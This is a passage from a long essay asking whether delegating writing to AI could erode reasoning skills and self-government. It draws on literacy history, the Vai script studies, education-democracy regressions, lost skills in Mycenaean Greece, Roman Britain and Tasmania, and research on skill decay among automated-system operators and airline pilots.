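Writing makes this kind of quiet adjustment difficult. Once the Greeks had written down Homer and Hesiod, later readers could see that the stories contradicted one another and no longer matched what people believed. Around 500 BCE Hecataeus called the tales the Greeks told "many and in my opinion ridiculous" and wrote his own version, which others could then criticize. Goody and Watt think this accumulation of written criticism mattered most. People in oral societies have doubts too, but unwritten doubts tend to be forgotten after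 the people who held them die.

They give logic a similar origin. A written word stays on the page, so a reader can try to define "justice" and check whether an argument uses it consistently. They also doubt that anyone could have composed or followed an argument as long as Plato's *Republic* without a written text. In 594 BCE, Athens displayed Solon's laws for the public to read. Noble families there had once held the right to interpret the law.

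The Greek alphabet matters to Goody and Watt's argument because it was easy to learn. Plato allowed three years for learning it, while a reader of Chinese needed to know at least 3,000 characters. Goody and Watt suggest the word "oligoliterate" for societies such as ancient Egypt and China, where a difficult script kept literacy within a small class.

Other scholars proposed different mechanisms. In *Preface to Plato* (1963), the classicist Eric Havelock argued that Greeks without writing had to keep their knowledge in verse, and learned it by becoming absorbed in the performance. Writing, he thought, freed them from that work and let them step back and question what they knew. Ong held that people who grow up with writing think more abstractly and analytically, even when they aren't reading or writing. The economic historian Harold Innis argued that clay and stone, which last but are hard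 to move, favored priesthoods and tradition, while light papyrus helped officials run distant provinces.

AI threatens some of these mechanisms more than others. Goody and Watt's requires lasting records and at least some people who compare them. A law or set of minutes drafted by a chatbot is still a record, and a critic can still find the contradictions in it. Havelock's mechanism also survives, since nobody has to go back to memorizing verse. Ong's is the most vulnerable because it depends on what ordinary people do in their own heads.

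Goody and Watt note that Greece also had growing trade, cheap imported papyrus and weak central government, and they doubt that the evidence can ever show whether the alphabet caused the change or was merely necessary for it. Olson, a psychologist who calls this line of thought "the literacy hypothesis", made the bolder claim that literacy gives individuals a distinct kind of logical ability. Researchers can test that claim on living people.

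### The Vai, who learned to write without going to school

This is hard to test because most people learn to read and write at school, where they also learn many other things. Psychologists who compared schooled and unschooled children couldn't tell whether literacy or the rest of their schooling made the difference. They could study literacy apart from schooling among the Vai of Liberia, who had invented a script for their own language about 150 years earlier and learned it from friends and relatives instead of at school.

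Scribner and Cole (1978), in *Literacy without Schooling*, gave questionnaires and tests to more than 700 Vai adults. Their laboratory's later account, *Setting Up Shop and the Early Use of Ethnographic Psychology* (LCHC), puts literacy at about 20% in Vai, 16% in Arabic and 6% in English. People used Arabic literacy mostly to read the Qur'an, and they learned English at school. Some read more than one script. If literacy itself improved reasoning, people who could read only Vai should have done better than people who could not read at all.

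| Task | Did Vai literacy help? |
|---|---|
| Sorting objects into groups and explaining why | No, but schooling did |
| Verbal reasoning | No, but schooling did |
| Explaining what is wrong with an ungrammatical sentence | Yes, somewhat |
| Teaching a new board game to someone who has never seen it | Yes, by a wide margin |
| Understanding a sentence played slowly, word by word | No |
| Understanding a sentence played slowly, syllable by syllable | Yes, for advanced readers |
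| Reading a phrase from a row of pictures that stand for sounds | Yes, especially when the sounds had to change |

Scribner and Cole designed the later tasks after watching what people did with the script. The Vai mostly used it for letters, which taxis carried from town to town. Each writer wrote between one and forty a month. A good letter began by telling the reader what it was about. Literate Vai explained the board game in the same way, saying that it was a race between two people before they gave the rules. They explained it better than nonliterate Vai did, both face to face and when dictating a letter.

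The syllable result has a similar explanation. Vai script has no spaces between words and doesn't mark tone, even though tone changes a word's meaning. Readers therefore say strings of syllables aloud in different ways until they make sense, much as in the listening task. As for grammar, *Reading :: The Psychology of Literacy* (Spinuzzi, 2018), a summary of Scribner and Cole's 1981 book, reports that literate Vai often discussed what counted as correct Vai. Their gain in grammar may have come as much from talking about letters as from writing them.

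The study comes closest to directly testing the broader claim in link 2, that years of writing make someone a better reasoner in general, and its result counts against that claim. Vai writers became better at the particular things their writing required, but they showed no general advantage. This result is more convincing because they had chosen to learn the script, and people who choose to learn a script would probably do a little better on tests anyway.

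The Vai used writing for few purposes, though. They wrote letters and kept business ledgers and lists of funeral gifts, and a few wrote histories or diaries. Scribner and Cole expected that where people write for many purposes, the separate skills might add up to something like a general one. A lawyer who drafts contracts, appeals and letters to clients writes for many more purposes than a Vai farmer. Scribner and Cole also warned teachers not to assume that essays produce logical thinking, adding that "Writing essays may be helpful, as may oral practices."

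This suggests that people who delegate their letters to AI will probably get worse at the skills that writing letters exercises, such as anticipating what a distant reader doesn't know. They may also get worse at judging a politician's argument if they were practicing that when they wrote, but many of them weren't.

### What rulers did with writing

The anthropologist Brian Street argued more broadly in *Literacy in Theory and Practice* (1984) that the effects of literacy depend on who teaches it, who controls it and what they want from it. Street criticized what he called the "autonomous" model, in which literacy has the same effects everywhere. In Iranian villages where Street did fieldwork, men who had learned to read at religious schools adapted the skill to keeping accounts in the fruit trade.

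Claude Lévi-Strauss had already made a darker argument in *Tristes Tropiques* (1955). He described a chief of the Nambikwara, a people in Brazil who had no writing. While handing out the visitors' gifts, the chief drew wavy lines on paper and pretended to read from them to impress his companions. The chief understood that writing conferred authority before he understood what it recorded. Lévi-Strauss concluded that the first function of writing had been to help some people dominate others. He suggested that modern governments, too, taught everyone to read partly so that nobody could plead ignorance of the law.

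Much of the ancient evidence fits the view that writing served domination. Goody and Watt quote an Egyptian text that urges its reader to learn writing and escape manual labor, since the scribe "is he who commands". Sumerian and Akkadian scribes treated their craft as a secret. Scott, in *Against the Grain*, describes record keeping as a way for early states to make their subjects "legible", meaning that officials could count them and so tax them and put them to work. But the archaeologist Fairservis notes that scholars have moved beyond the view that early writing did little more than extend political rule.

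Writing and states tend to appear together, but that doesn't show which produced the other, since a state that already collects grain has good reason to keep records. Carugati and Benati observe in *Writing and the Early State* that there are many theories but little formal testing. They cite the political scientist David Stasavage's 2021 work on writing and the origins of the state, and ask whether writing also made Mesopotamian states more capable.

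Stasavage's *The Decline and Rise of Democracy* (2020) argues that early rulers who didn't know what their people produced had to consult them to collect taxes. Rulers with a bureaucracy could find out for themselves, so they needed their people's consent less. If this is right, officials' use of writing could strengthen a state while making its people less free.

The Inca ruled perhaps ten million people without writing in the usual sense. They kept records on khipus, sets of knotted cords in which the type and position of a knot stood for a number in base ten. Trained keepers used them to record the census and the labor that each community owed. Scholars still disagree about whether some khipus also recorded names or stories. The Inca are a counterexample to the 1952 claim by Ignace Gelb, a historian of writing quoted by Fairservis, that civilization could not exist without writing, though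 their government did need reliable records and people who could read them.

Self-government therefore depends less on whether a society has writing than on who can use it. Paul Graham's prediction of a world split into "writes" and "write-nots", people who can write and people who can't, looks a little like a return to ancient societies where few were literate. One large difference is that an ancient Egyptian farmer couldn't read the tax register or ask anyone impartial to explain it, whereas a modern citizen can get a plain summary of a tax law from a chatbot in seconds. This gives the citizen more power over officials, provided the summary is accurate and the citizen could tell if it weren't.

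### How many Athenians could read

Athens is the usual evidence that democracy needs widespread literacy. Goody and Watt say that most free citizens in the fifth century BCE could apparently read the laws. They also argue that ostracism, the vote by which Athenians could exile a politician for ten years, assumed a literate public, because 6,000 citizens each had to write a name on a piece of broken pottery.

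William Harris gave a much lower estimate in *Ancient Literacy* (1989), putting the share of Attica's population who could read and write at no more than about 10 to 15%. Adult male citizens, the only people who could vote, made up perhaps one resident in seven, so even this low figure could include most voters if hardly anyone else could read. But Harris thought that most citizens probably couldn't read.

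The evidence from ostracism is mixed. In a well near the Acropolis, archaeologists found about 190 potsherds with the name of the politician Themistocles, written by only 14 people. His opponents had apparently prepared the votes to hand out. Plutarch tells of a farmer who couldn't write and asked a stranger, who was in fact Aristides, to put the name Aristides on his potsherd. Aristides asked what harm Aristides had done him. The farmer said none, but he was tired of hearing him called "the Just". Aristides wrote his own name on the potsherd and handed it back.

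The farmer, if he existed, made the decision himself and delegated only the writing, which worked because his scribe was honest. Someone who picked up a ready-made vote for exiling Themistocles delegated more than the writing. Athens seems to have tolerated both practices, and it also had a great deal of spoken argument in the assembly and the courts. Its democracy needed written laws and enough readers to hold officials to them, but it probably didn't need most citizens to write well.

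### Whether education makes countries democratic

Modern data allow a larger test, although they measure education rather than writing. Glaeser, Ponzetto and Shleifer (2007), in *Why does democracy need education?*, report a correlation of 0.74 between years of schooling in 1960 and a standard index of democracy in 91 countries. Among countries with almost no democracy in 1960, those with more schooling became more democratic over the next forty years. Countries that were more democratic at the start did not later gain more schooling.

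Glaeser and colleagues argue that schools help democracy mainly by teaching people to deal with one another, rather than to reason. This makes people better at persuading their friends to take part in politics. A dictatorship can reward its few supporters and punish those who don't turn out, but each potential supporter of a democracy has little personal reason to show up. Better persuasion helps any political movement, but it helps democracy most because democracy has the largest base of potential supporters. In US surveys, educated people are more likely to vote, contact officials and write to newspapers. They don't necessarily favor democracy, since students also strongly supported Mussolini and Hitler.

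If this account is right, a generation that writes with AI could still govern itself well as long as it goes to school and learns to organize. Studying alone with a chatbot would then weaken that ability more than having a chatbot write its essays.

Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues (2005), in *From Education to Democracy?*, doubt that education causes democracy at all. Rich, stable countries may have both for reasons that go back centuries. To remove such lasting differences, they compared each country with itself over time, using 108 countries between 1965 and 2000 and the equation

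*d*ᵢₜ = α*d*ᵢ,ₜ₋₁ + γ*s*ᵢ,ₜ₋₁ + μₜ + δᵢ + *u*ᵢₜ

with these symbols:

- *d*ᵢₜ is the democracy score of country *i* in period *t*, from 0 to 1, with periods five years apart.
- *s*ᵢ,ₜ₋₁ is the average years of schooling among adults in the previous period.
- α measures how much democracy persists from one period to the next.
- γ is the effect of an extra year of schooling, which is what they want to know.
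- μₜ captures worldwide changes in that period, and δᵢ captures everything about a country that stays fixed.
- *u*ᵢₜ is whatever remains unexplained.

Without δᵢ, the estimate of γ was 0.027. Since democracy persists, an extra year of schooling would eventually raise the democracy score by 0.027/(1 − 0.709), or about 0.093, which is large compared with the average country's score of 0.57. With δᵢ included, the estimate fell to −0.005. Democracy scores did not rise more in countries where schooling rose more.

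This seriously weakens the usual evidence, but it doesn't prove that education has no effect. The second estimate has a standard error of 0.019, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.042 to 0.032, which includes both zero and the original estimate of 0.027. Two more elaborate methods gave estimates of about −0.018 and −0.017, with intervals that barely exclude 0.027. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that education might have an effect over 50 or 100 years, which their data couldn't detect.

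Later work has mostly challenged the method. Schooling changes slowly, so comparing a country with itself over a few decades loses most of the information. Glaeser and colleagues point to two studies, by Castelló-Climent and by Bobba and Coviello, that used a statistical technique better suited to slow-moving data and found that education promotes democracy, even after allowing for fixed differences between countries. *The Democratic Transition* (Murtin and Wacziarg, 2011) used a longer record, from 1870 to 2000. It found that primary schooling strongly predicted later democracy, more so than income did, and found no robust evidence that democracy affected schooling.

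On balance, this evidence suggests that education has some long-run effect on democracy, though the size is uncertain. Most people learn to read and write in primary school, so the finding from the longer record fits the idea that basic literacy matters. But schools also teach arithmetic and obedience, so average years of schooling can't isolate the effect of literacy. Prussia's king made rural children attend school in 1763 with no intention of giving them a vote. Murtin and Wacziarg cite a study in Kenya by Friedman and colleagues (2011), which found that more education strengthened people's ethnic identification and did not make their attitudes more democratic.

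None of these studies observed a country where people spend as long in school as before but learn less there, which is what the argument about AI predicts. Economists who measure education by years of schooling would miss that decline.

### Reading was declining before chatbots

Tests of adults can detect a change like that. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich countries, tested adults' literacy in 31 countries and regions for the second round of its Survey of Adult Skills, published in December 2024. Among the 27 that had also taken part about a decade earlier, average literacy had risen significantly in only two, Finland and Denmark, fallen in 11 and stayed roughly level in the rest. In the United States, the share of adults at the lowest levels, who can manage only short and simple texts, rose from 19% in 2017 to 28% in 2023.

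Aging and migration explain part of the change in some countries, and fewer people now agree to take such tests, which makes comparisons less reliable. The survey also tests reading and doesn't require anyone to compose an argument, so it could miss a large decline in writing, or register a decline in reading among people who never wrote much.

In *The dawn of the post-literate society* (2025), the Times columnist James Marriott argues that mass reading in the eighteenth century helped bring about the Enlightenment and modern democracy, and that smartphones are now reversing this. Much like Ong, he thinks print trains people in long, orderly arguments, while screens train them in something more like gossip. Professors at selective American universities told Rose Horowitch, for *The Elite College Students Who Can't Read Books* (The Atlantic, 2024), that many students now struggle to finish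 a book. Some had never had to read a whole one in high school, where teachers had turned to short excerpts, partly to prepare students for standardized tests.

Marriott's history relies on the strong version of the literacy thesis, so it has the same problems. If literacy's effects depend on how people use it, as the Vai study suggests, then the number of people who read novels is a poor guide to how well the public can follow a budget debate. But reading has declined. In American time-use surveys, the share of people who read for pleasure on a given day fell from 28% in 2004 to 16% in 2023.

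Chatbots can't have caused much of this. The OECD tested people in 2022 and 2023, so even the last of them had had ChatGPT for less than a year. By then, American reading for pleasure had been falling for almost two decades. Anyone who blames AI for a future drop in literacy will have to show that the drop is steeper than the one already under way.

The OECD also found that in many countries the weakest readers had declined the most, while the strongest had held steady or improved. This gap in reading, similar to the one Graham predicts in writing, was already widening before AI could have contributed to it.

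## Societies that lost skills

Whole societies have lost skills, which is the extreme case of link 4 and goes far beyond falling test scores. Archaeologists have studied the script of Mycenaean Greece, the pottery and masonry of Roman Britain, and the tools of Tasmania closely enough to ask why people lost these skills and what harm followed.

### The script that vanished with the palaces

The Mycenaean Greeks, Cunha's example of a society that lost writing, used Linear B for about 250 years, mostly to scratch records into damp clay. Scholars tell the writers apart by their handwriting. *Comments on Mycenaean Literacy* (Palaima, 1987) reports 60 to 100 writers at Knossos, 33 to 45 at Pylos, 14 at Mycenae and 4 at Thebes. *Scribes and their handnotes* (Evrenopoulos, 2024) puts the number at Pylos at 38 to 42, possibly as many as 50, in a kingdom of perhaps 50,000 people. The true numbers were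 probably higher, because clay records survive only where a fire baked them, and those at Pylos seem to cover just a few months.

Almost everything they wrote was bookkeeping. Of the 4,806 inscriptions Palaima counted, only nine might be anything else, and those are scraps of words painted on cups and bowls. Evrenopoulos thinks even the main collection at Pylos consisted of rough temporary notes. A reader often had to know who had written a note and why, because an abbreviation such as *ko* could mean a boy or coriander.

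Linear B, the Mycenaean script, was simple enough to be used more widely. It had 59 core signs, and Greek speakers on Cyprus used a similar script of 55 or 56 signs for epitaphs, verse, a contract and soldiers' graffiti. They kept it until the late third century BCE, at least five centuries after the alphabet became available. Linear B had a narrower circle of users. According to *Aegean Bronze Age literacy and its consequences*, scribes taught new ones individually, as the need arose. When the palaces burned around 1200 BCE, the scribes lost their employer and their reason to teach anyone else.

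Greeks then went without writing for more than four centuries, until they adapted the Phoenician alphabet. Some of their earliest surviving texts in the new alphabet are lines of verse scratched on a wine jug and a drinking cup, whereas the Mycenaeans are not known to have written down any verse.

This account may partly reflect where archaeologists dug. *Epigraphy, Archaeology, and our Understanding of the Mycenaean World* notes that the tablets came from sites that excavators could identify with great centers in the *Iliad*, and that scholars quickly concluded that only the palace elite wrote. Any letters or poems on papyrus or leather would have rotted. But if many people outside the palaces had been able to write, some would probably have kept writing after 1200 BC.

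Losing Linear B itself did no obvious harm. Nobody needed to keep records of the palaces' sheep once the palaces were gone, and poets composed the tradition behind the *Iliad* without writing. Greeks in the centuries that followed were poorer and lived in fewer, smaller settlements, but the collapse of the palace economy is enough to explain that.

### Britain without the potter's wheel

Britain lost skills that had benefited ordinary people, as the historian and archaeologist Bryan Ward-Perkins describes in *The Fall of Rome and the End of Civilization* (2005). Under Roman rule, large potteries sold good wheel-thrown tableware even to modest farming households, and builders used mortared stone, brick and roof tiles. Rome stopped governing Britain around 410. Within decades, builders had switched almost entirely to timber and thatch, and potters had stopped using the wheel, which did not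 return for almost 300 years. Ward-Perkins argues that the economy became simpler than it had been before the Romans came, when people in southern Britain already made pots on a wheel.

The potteries had depended on a large market, sustained by roads, coins and the pay of soldiers and officials. When that market shrank, a specialist potter could no longer sell enough to make a living. Much of what potters and masons knew was tacit knowledge, which is hard to write down and is mostly learned by working beside someone who has it. A single generation without apprentices could end a craft, and recovering it often meant bringing in people who still practiced it. The monk Bede records that Benedict Biscop, who founded a monastery in Northumbria in the 670s, brought masons from Gaul to build it in the Roman manner, and then glassmakers, who taught the English their craft.

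Other historians think Ward-Perkins makes the end of Roman Britain sound too catastrophic. James Gerrard, in *The Ruin of Roman Britain* (2013), argues that farming adapted once it no longer had to produce a surplus for the Roman state. Susan Oosthuizen, in *The Emergence of the English* (2019), stresses that people kept working much of the same land. The excavators of Wroxeter, a Roman town near the Welsh border, reported large, planned timber buildings from well after 410, though the archaeologist Alan Lane has since questioned their evidence. These disagreements are mostly about how much people suffered. A family could still cook in an ugly handmade pot and no longer had to pay Roman taxes. There is much less dispute that the potter's wheel went out of use.

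### How an island could lose its tools

Tasmanians lost skills without the fall of a state, so their losses need a different explanation. Rising seas cut the island off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) reports that when Europeans arrived, Tasmanians used only about 24 kinds of tool, while Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of those and hundreds more. At one site, people left one bone tool for every three stone tools 7,000 years ago, but only one for every fifteen by 4,000 years ago. Soon afterwards bone tools disappeared. Fish bones also vanished from the island's sites about 3,800 years ago, although fish were plentiful.

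The archaeologist Rhys Jones called this a "slow strangulation of the mind". Henrich instead assumes that Tasmanians were as able as anyone else, and blames the small number of people they could learn from. His model follows one skill, such as making bone tools, from one generation to the next:

1. There are *N* people with different levels of skill. Their levels follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail of unusually skilled people. The parameter β measures how widely they vary. On average, the best of them exceeds the group's average by β ln *N*, so a larger group has a better best person.
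2. Every learner copies that best person. Copying is imperfect, and the most likely result falls short of the original by α.
3. Learners also differ from one another by β, through luck, mistakes and experiments. Because a few do unusually well, their average is 0.577β above the most likely result.

The change in average skill over a generation is the sum of these three effects:

Δ*z̄* = β ln *N* − α + 0.577β = −α + β(0.577 + ln *N*)

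The skill holds steady when this is zero, which happens when ln *N* = α/β − 0.577. The critical number of learners is therefore

*N*\* = e^(α/β − 0.577)

The ratio α/β measures how hard the skill is to pass on. For a ratio of 7, the critical number of learners, *N*\*, is e^6.423, or about 616. Each extra point multiplies that number by about 2.7, so a ratio of 8 requires about 1,674 learners and a ratio of 9 about 4,550. Below the critical number, even the best learner usually fails to match the previous generation's best, and the skill slowly declines.

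Henrich estimates that only 800 to 1,000 of Tasmania's roughly 4,000 people were learners of a given skill, because men and women did different work and he excludes children. A thousand learners could keep improving a skill with a ratio of 7 but would gradually lose one with a ratio of 8. With 4,000 learners, they could have kept that skill too. This would explain how Tasmanians' stone tools improved slightly while their bone tools disappeared.

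The model has an unexpected implication for AI because *N* counts learners, not inhabitants. Suppose ten million people in a country learn to write well, and then 99% of them stop. If the formula is taken literally, the ratio for the hardest skill the country can sustain falls from 16.7 to 12.1. The remaining 100,000 writers could sustain all but the skills that are hardest to pass on.

The other parameters could change too. A good AI tutor might reduce α, the loss in copying. But if everyone learned from the same few chatbots they might vary less, and a lower β makes a skill harder to sustain, because there are fewer lucky departures for the next generation to copy. *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits* found that when many people learn from one source, the group can behave like a much smaller one. (Economists have separately modeled how a community's shared knowledge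 could fall to zero, a state they call knowledge collapse.)

### Whether Tasmanians lost anything they needed

The anthropologist Dwight Read, an early critic, argues in *Tasmanian Knowledge and Skill* (2006) that Tasmanians had tools good enough for what they did, and that people lose skills more often because they change their technology or their way of getting food than because they run short of experts. Andersson and Read add in *The Evolution of Cultural Complexity* (2016) that Tasmanians mostly made bone points during very cold periods, probably to sew simple clothing, and needed them less once the climate warmed. Giving up fish may not have hurt them much either, since the species they had caught was lean and their diet was already high in protein.

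Henrich had anticipated the argument about climate. The peoples of Tierra del Fuego lived in a similar but colder place, and they had bows, nets, fishing spears and sewn clothing. They were also at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and stayed in contact with larger groups to the north. The comparison makes it harder to believe that Tasmanians had no use for such things, but it doesn't show that they once had all of them.

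Vaesen, Collard and colleagues object in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016) that bone points are the only artifact Tasmanians are known to have stopped making. Bone points were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. Tasmanians went on making woven baskets, bark canoes and waterproof shelters, which are all harder to make. This is a serious problem for Henrich's model, which predicts that people lose the hardest skills first.

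Vaesen and colleagues also dispute the assumption that everyone copies the most skilled person. In simulations where people learn only from a parent, or copy whatever is most common, population size does not affect skill. The model they criticize also leaves out the possibility that a shrinking group could compensate by practicing more.

Henrich (2006), in *Understanding Cultural Evolutionary Models*, had already defended the assumption as cautious, because learners who can't find the best person will lose skills more easily. He also worked out a version in which people copy the best person only a proportion *p* of the time and otherwise copy a parent. This multiplies the rate of change by *p* but leaves the critical number the same. However, the equation assumes that nothing is lost when people copy a parent, which is hard to reconcile with the rest of the model.

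Evidence from other societies is mixed on whether population size affects the complexity of tools. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) compared 40 farming and herding groups and found that larger ones had more varied and complex tools. But larger societies also have more specialists, which could produce the same pattern. Of the eight studies that Vaesen and colleagues considered adequate tests, six found no effect of population size. A group of only about 400 Inuit in eastern Greenland made a harpoon with 36 parts.

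Henrich, Boyd and colleagues reply in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* (2016) that what matters is how many people share what they know, not the size of the whole population. They also cite laboratory experiments, including one in which groups of 2 to 16 people saw earlier attempts at drawing a simple arrowhead and a complex fishing net, then earned points by drawing one of them. Larger groups were more likely to keep drawing the net. But Andersson and Read observe that larger groups would have that advantage by chance even if nobody learned from anyone else, and that groups of 16 scored worse than groups of 8.

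The model shows that a society could lose a skill without collapsing and without anyone becoming less intelligent. Tasmania is weak evidence that this has happened. The Torres Islands in the Pacific may be a better example of a harmful loss. The anthropologist W. H. R. Rivers reported in 1912 that people there had lost the ability to build seaworthy canoes. According to Henrich, they were left with bamboo rafts that were useless for fishing and too flimsy to reach other island groups. They had the materials for canoes, and it is hard to believe that islanders didn't need canoes.

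### Which came first

In the argument about AI, people lose skills and their institutions then get worse. In Greece and Britain, the institutions failed first. Officials at Pylos were still keeping written accounts in the palace's last months, and British potters were still using the wheel in the late fourth century. Nothing suggests that Mycenaean kings fell because their clerks could no longer write. These cases show that skills can depend on institutions, but they don't support link 5, which requires that losing skills makes institutions worse.

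Losing a skill might still make government harder to rebuild. In a doctoral thesis on Greece from about 1300 to 900 BCE, Peters (2008) asks why nobody restored the Mycenaean political institutions and looks for the answer in social relationships inside and outside the palaces. In Britain, at least, people restored government before the crafts. Northumbria was already a powerful kingdom when Biscop sent to Gaul for masons.

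The order of events in Greece and Britain doesn't rule out the sequence that critics of AI fear, in which skills decline first and government fails afterward. A slow decline in how well officials reasoned would leave fewer archaeological traces than a burned palace. But anyone who cites the loss of Linear B as a warning about chatbots needs a separate reason to think that losing skills can cause political collapse as well as result from it.

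### Skills that people replaced

People have also given up many skills without evident harm because they had found a better method. The people of Cyprus eventually dropped a script very similar to that of Mycenaean Greece, but unlike the Mycenaean Greeks they could still write, because they had the alphabet by then. Engineers who gave up slide rules for calculators could likewise still get their answers.

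For centuries, households in Roman Britain could buy better pots than they could make, so fewer people needed to know how to make them. Ward-Perkins argues that this dependence on distant specialists made the later economic collapse much worse. When the potteries closed, most people had no local craft to fall back on, which helps explain why Britain ended up with worse pottery than it had before the Romans came.

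The loss of pottery skills is a closer parallel to AI than the end of Linear B. The Mycenaeans stopped writing because nobody wanted the records any more, whereas people who delegate a letter to a chatbot still want the letter. Like the people who bought pots, they can go a long time without noticing that they have lost the skill, as long as the supply continues and stays good. A sudden end to the supply seems less likely for AI, since anyone can keep a copy of a downloadable model. A decline in quality is harder to guard against, because a buyer can see that a pot leaks but may need some skill in reasoning to see that an argument is flawed.

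## How skills fade when machines do the work

Long before chatbots, engineers worried about the skills of people who supervise machines, because these people sometimes have to take over the work. Machines have done some of the skilled work in industrial plants, cockpits, clinics and offices for years, so researchers can test link 3, that people's unaided performance falls, on professionals doing their own jobs.

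### The operator who waits for emergencies

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described the problem in industrial plants. Designers may see human operators as unreliable and inefficient, so they automate as much as they can. The operators are left with the tasks the designers couldn't automate, usually watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

Taking over from an automated system requires skill at the controls. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with a few adjustments, while a novice makes the output swing above and below the target. Operators lose this skill when they don't use it, so a veteran who has spent years monitoring an automated process may handle the controls like a novice. The loss matters more in an emergency, because something is already wrong with the process and the operator needs more skill than usual.

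The operator also has to work out what has gone wrong. People remember best what they use often, and Bainbridge argued that operators learn how a plant behaves only by controlling it and seeing what happens. They also need to know what the plant is doing at that moment. Operators who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone who takes over from a computer in an emergency has no time to do this.

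Monitoring a machine is also hard. Experiments have found that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on something that rarely changes. And if a computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does it faster, the person can't check each decision and can only judge whether it seems acceptable. An official who approves a chatbot's summary of 2,000 public comments is in much the same position.

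Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automatic systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice. She also reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of people who had once run them by hand. Those people could lose their skills without practice, and their successors might never develop them.

Bainbridge based this argument on other people's studies and did not measure how much skill operators lose. The argument also matters most when there is little time to act. Bainbridge suggested shutting a plant down automatically if that was simple and cheap. Most writing can also be paused, unlike an aircraft in flight. A lawyer whose chatbot drafts a bad contract can usually spend another day on it.

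### How fast unused skills fade

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined 178 results from studies in which people learned a skill, stopped using it and took a test later. The change in their scores, *d*, is in standard deviations, the same unit as the effects in the classroom experiments on writing. A negative *d* means people scored lower after the gap than just after training.

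For gaps of more than a year, the paper's summary gives a *d* of −1.4, while its detailed results give −1.27. Both losses are large. If scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of −1.27 means that the average person who had stopped practicing would do worse than about 90% of people fresh from training, and a *d* of −1.4 raises that to about 92%. Arthur and colleagues describe the loss as performing at "less than 92%" of the earlier level, which makes it sound mild, but *d* doesn't measure the percentage of earlier performance that people retain.

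The one-year figure comes from only three results, though, and the losses did not grow steadily with time. The average *d* was −1.01 after gaps of one to seven days, −0.65 after one to three months, and −1.03 after six months to a year. Different studies tested different tasks, so these averages don't show how any one skill fades.

The type of skill made a clearer difference. People lost more on cognitive tasks, such as solving problems and making decisions (−1.15), than on physical ones (−0.75). Accuracy also fell about three times as much (−1.00) as speed (−0.32). Reasoning is a cognitive skill in which accuracy matters more than speed, so this evidence suggests that people lose it easily.

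Newer research gives better estimates of the pace, at least for skills with a physical component. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) drew on 457 reports and found that accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations a month and speed by 0.06. People lost half their training gains after about six and a half months for accuracy and 13 months for speed. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, which covered research relevant to workplaces, found a smaller average loss of 0.38 standard deviations and no clear linear relationship with time.

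These rates are a poor guide to what AI will do to an experienced professional's skills. About 88% of the results that Arthur and colleagues combined came from laboratories, and all the results were for people who had completely stopped using the skill. An attorney with twenty years of practice has learned far more than a laboratory volunteer, and will probably keep doing some of the work. Earlier reviewers thought that continuing to practice after mastering a skill was the best protection against forgetting it. Arthur and colleagues found only a weak effect, but few of the studies they combined had reported how much extra practice people got.

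### What airline pilots forget

Airline pilots work every day, but computers do much of their flying. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 pilots with an average of nearly 18,000 flying hours in a Boeing 747-400 simulator and took the automation away piece by piece.

The pilots' hand-flying skills held up fairly well, though only two of the 16 said they ever practiced with both the autopilot and the flight director (a display that shows pilots how to move the controls) turned off. Flying an arrival that way, the pilots went off course on one of 48 assignments. They missed 15% of their assigned speeds, compared with 8% with the autopilot, and 10% of their assigned altitudes, compared with 2%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

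The pilots had more trouble navigating without the flight computer. All 16 had once trained to navigate by radio beacons, but none still practiced it. Nearly all could still tune a beacon and fly to it, but they struggled to keep track of where they were and what came next. Seven misjudged the missed approach point, where a pilot who can't see the runway must abandon the landing. Three descended below the published minimum altitude. Only one pilot got through the exercise without an error.

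The researchers then secretly disabled the system that warns of instrument failures, and made some instruments fail. When the pilot's altimeter went wrong, 12 of the 16 pilots followed it more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude, although other altimeters in the cockpit still worked. When every airspeed reading went wrong, 15 pilots flew on until the stall warning went off, meaning the wings were close to losing lift. Most then correctly lowered the nose, but only five added power. Half the pilots set off the warning at least four times.

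Casner and colleagues think pilots keep their cognitive skills by following along as the computer flies. About every two minutes, they asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. The pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). But inattentive pilots may simply be worse pilots, with or without automation. And because nobody had tested these 16 pilots earlier in their careers, the study can't show that their skills had declined. Mengelkoch and colleagues (1971) trained pilots, then tested them again after four months without flying. Those pilots had also kept their hand skills and lost much of their cognitive skill.

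*Flying the Needles* (2016), a study by Haslbeck and Hoermann, seems to contradict this. They had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month and rely heavily on automation, flew it noticeably less precisely than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted precision better than total experience or time since flight school.

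Both results can be true. Casner and colleagues counted only errors that mattered in operation, such as straying more than 10 knots from an assigned speed, whereas Haslbeck and Hoermann scored how far each pilot deviated from the ideal path. A pilot can lose some precision and still land safely. Haslbeck and Hoermann also had eight times as many pilots, including a better-practiced group for comparison. Long-haul crews' manual flying skills probably decline, but not usually enough to be dangerous. Haslbeck and Hoermann's study can't separate the effect of automation from the effect of making fewer landings.

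The crash of Air France flight 447 in June 2009 began with the same kind of failure that Casner and colleagues later simulated. According to the report by the BEA, France's air accident investigators, ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed on an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, and the autopilot disconnected. The copilot at the controls pulled the nose up until the plane stalled, and the crew never understood that they were stalling. The plane hit the Atlantic a little over four minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people aboard.

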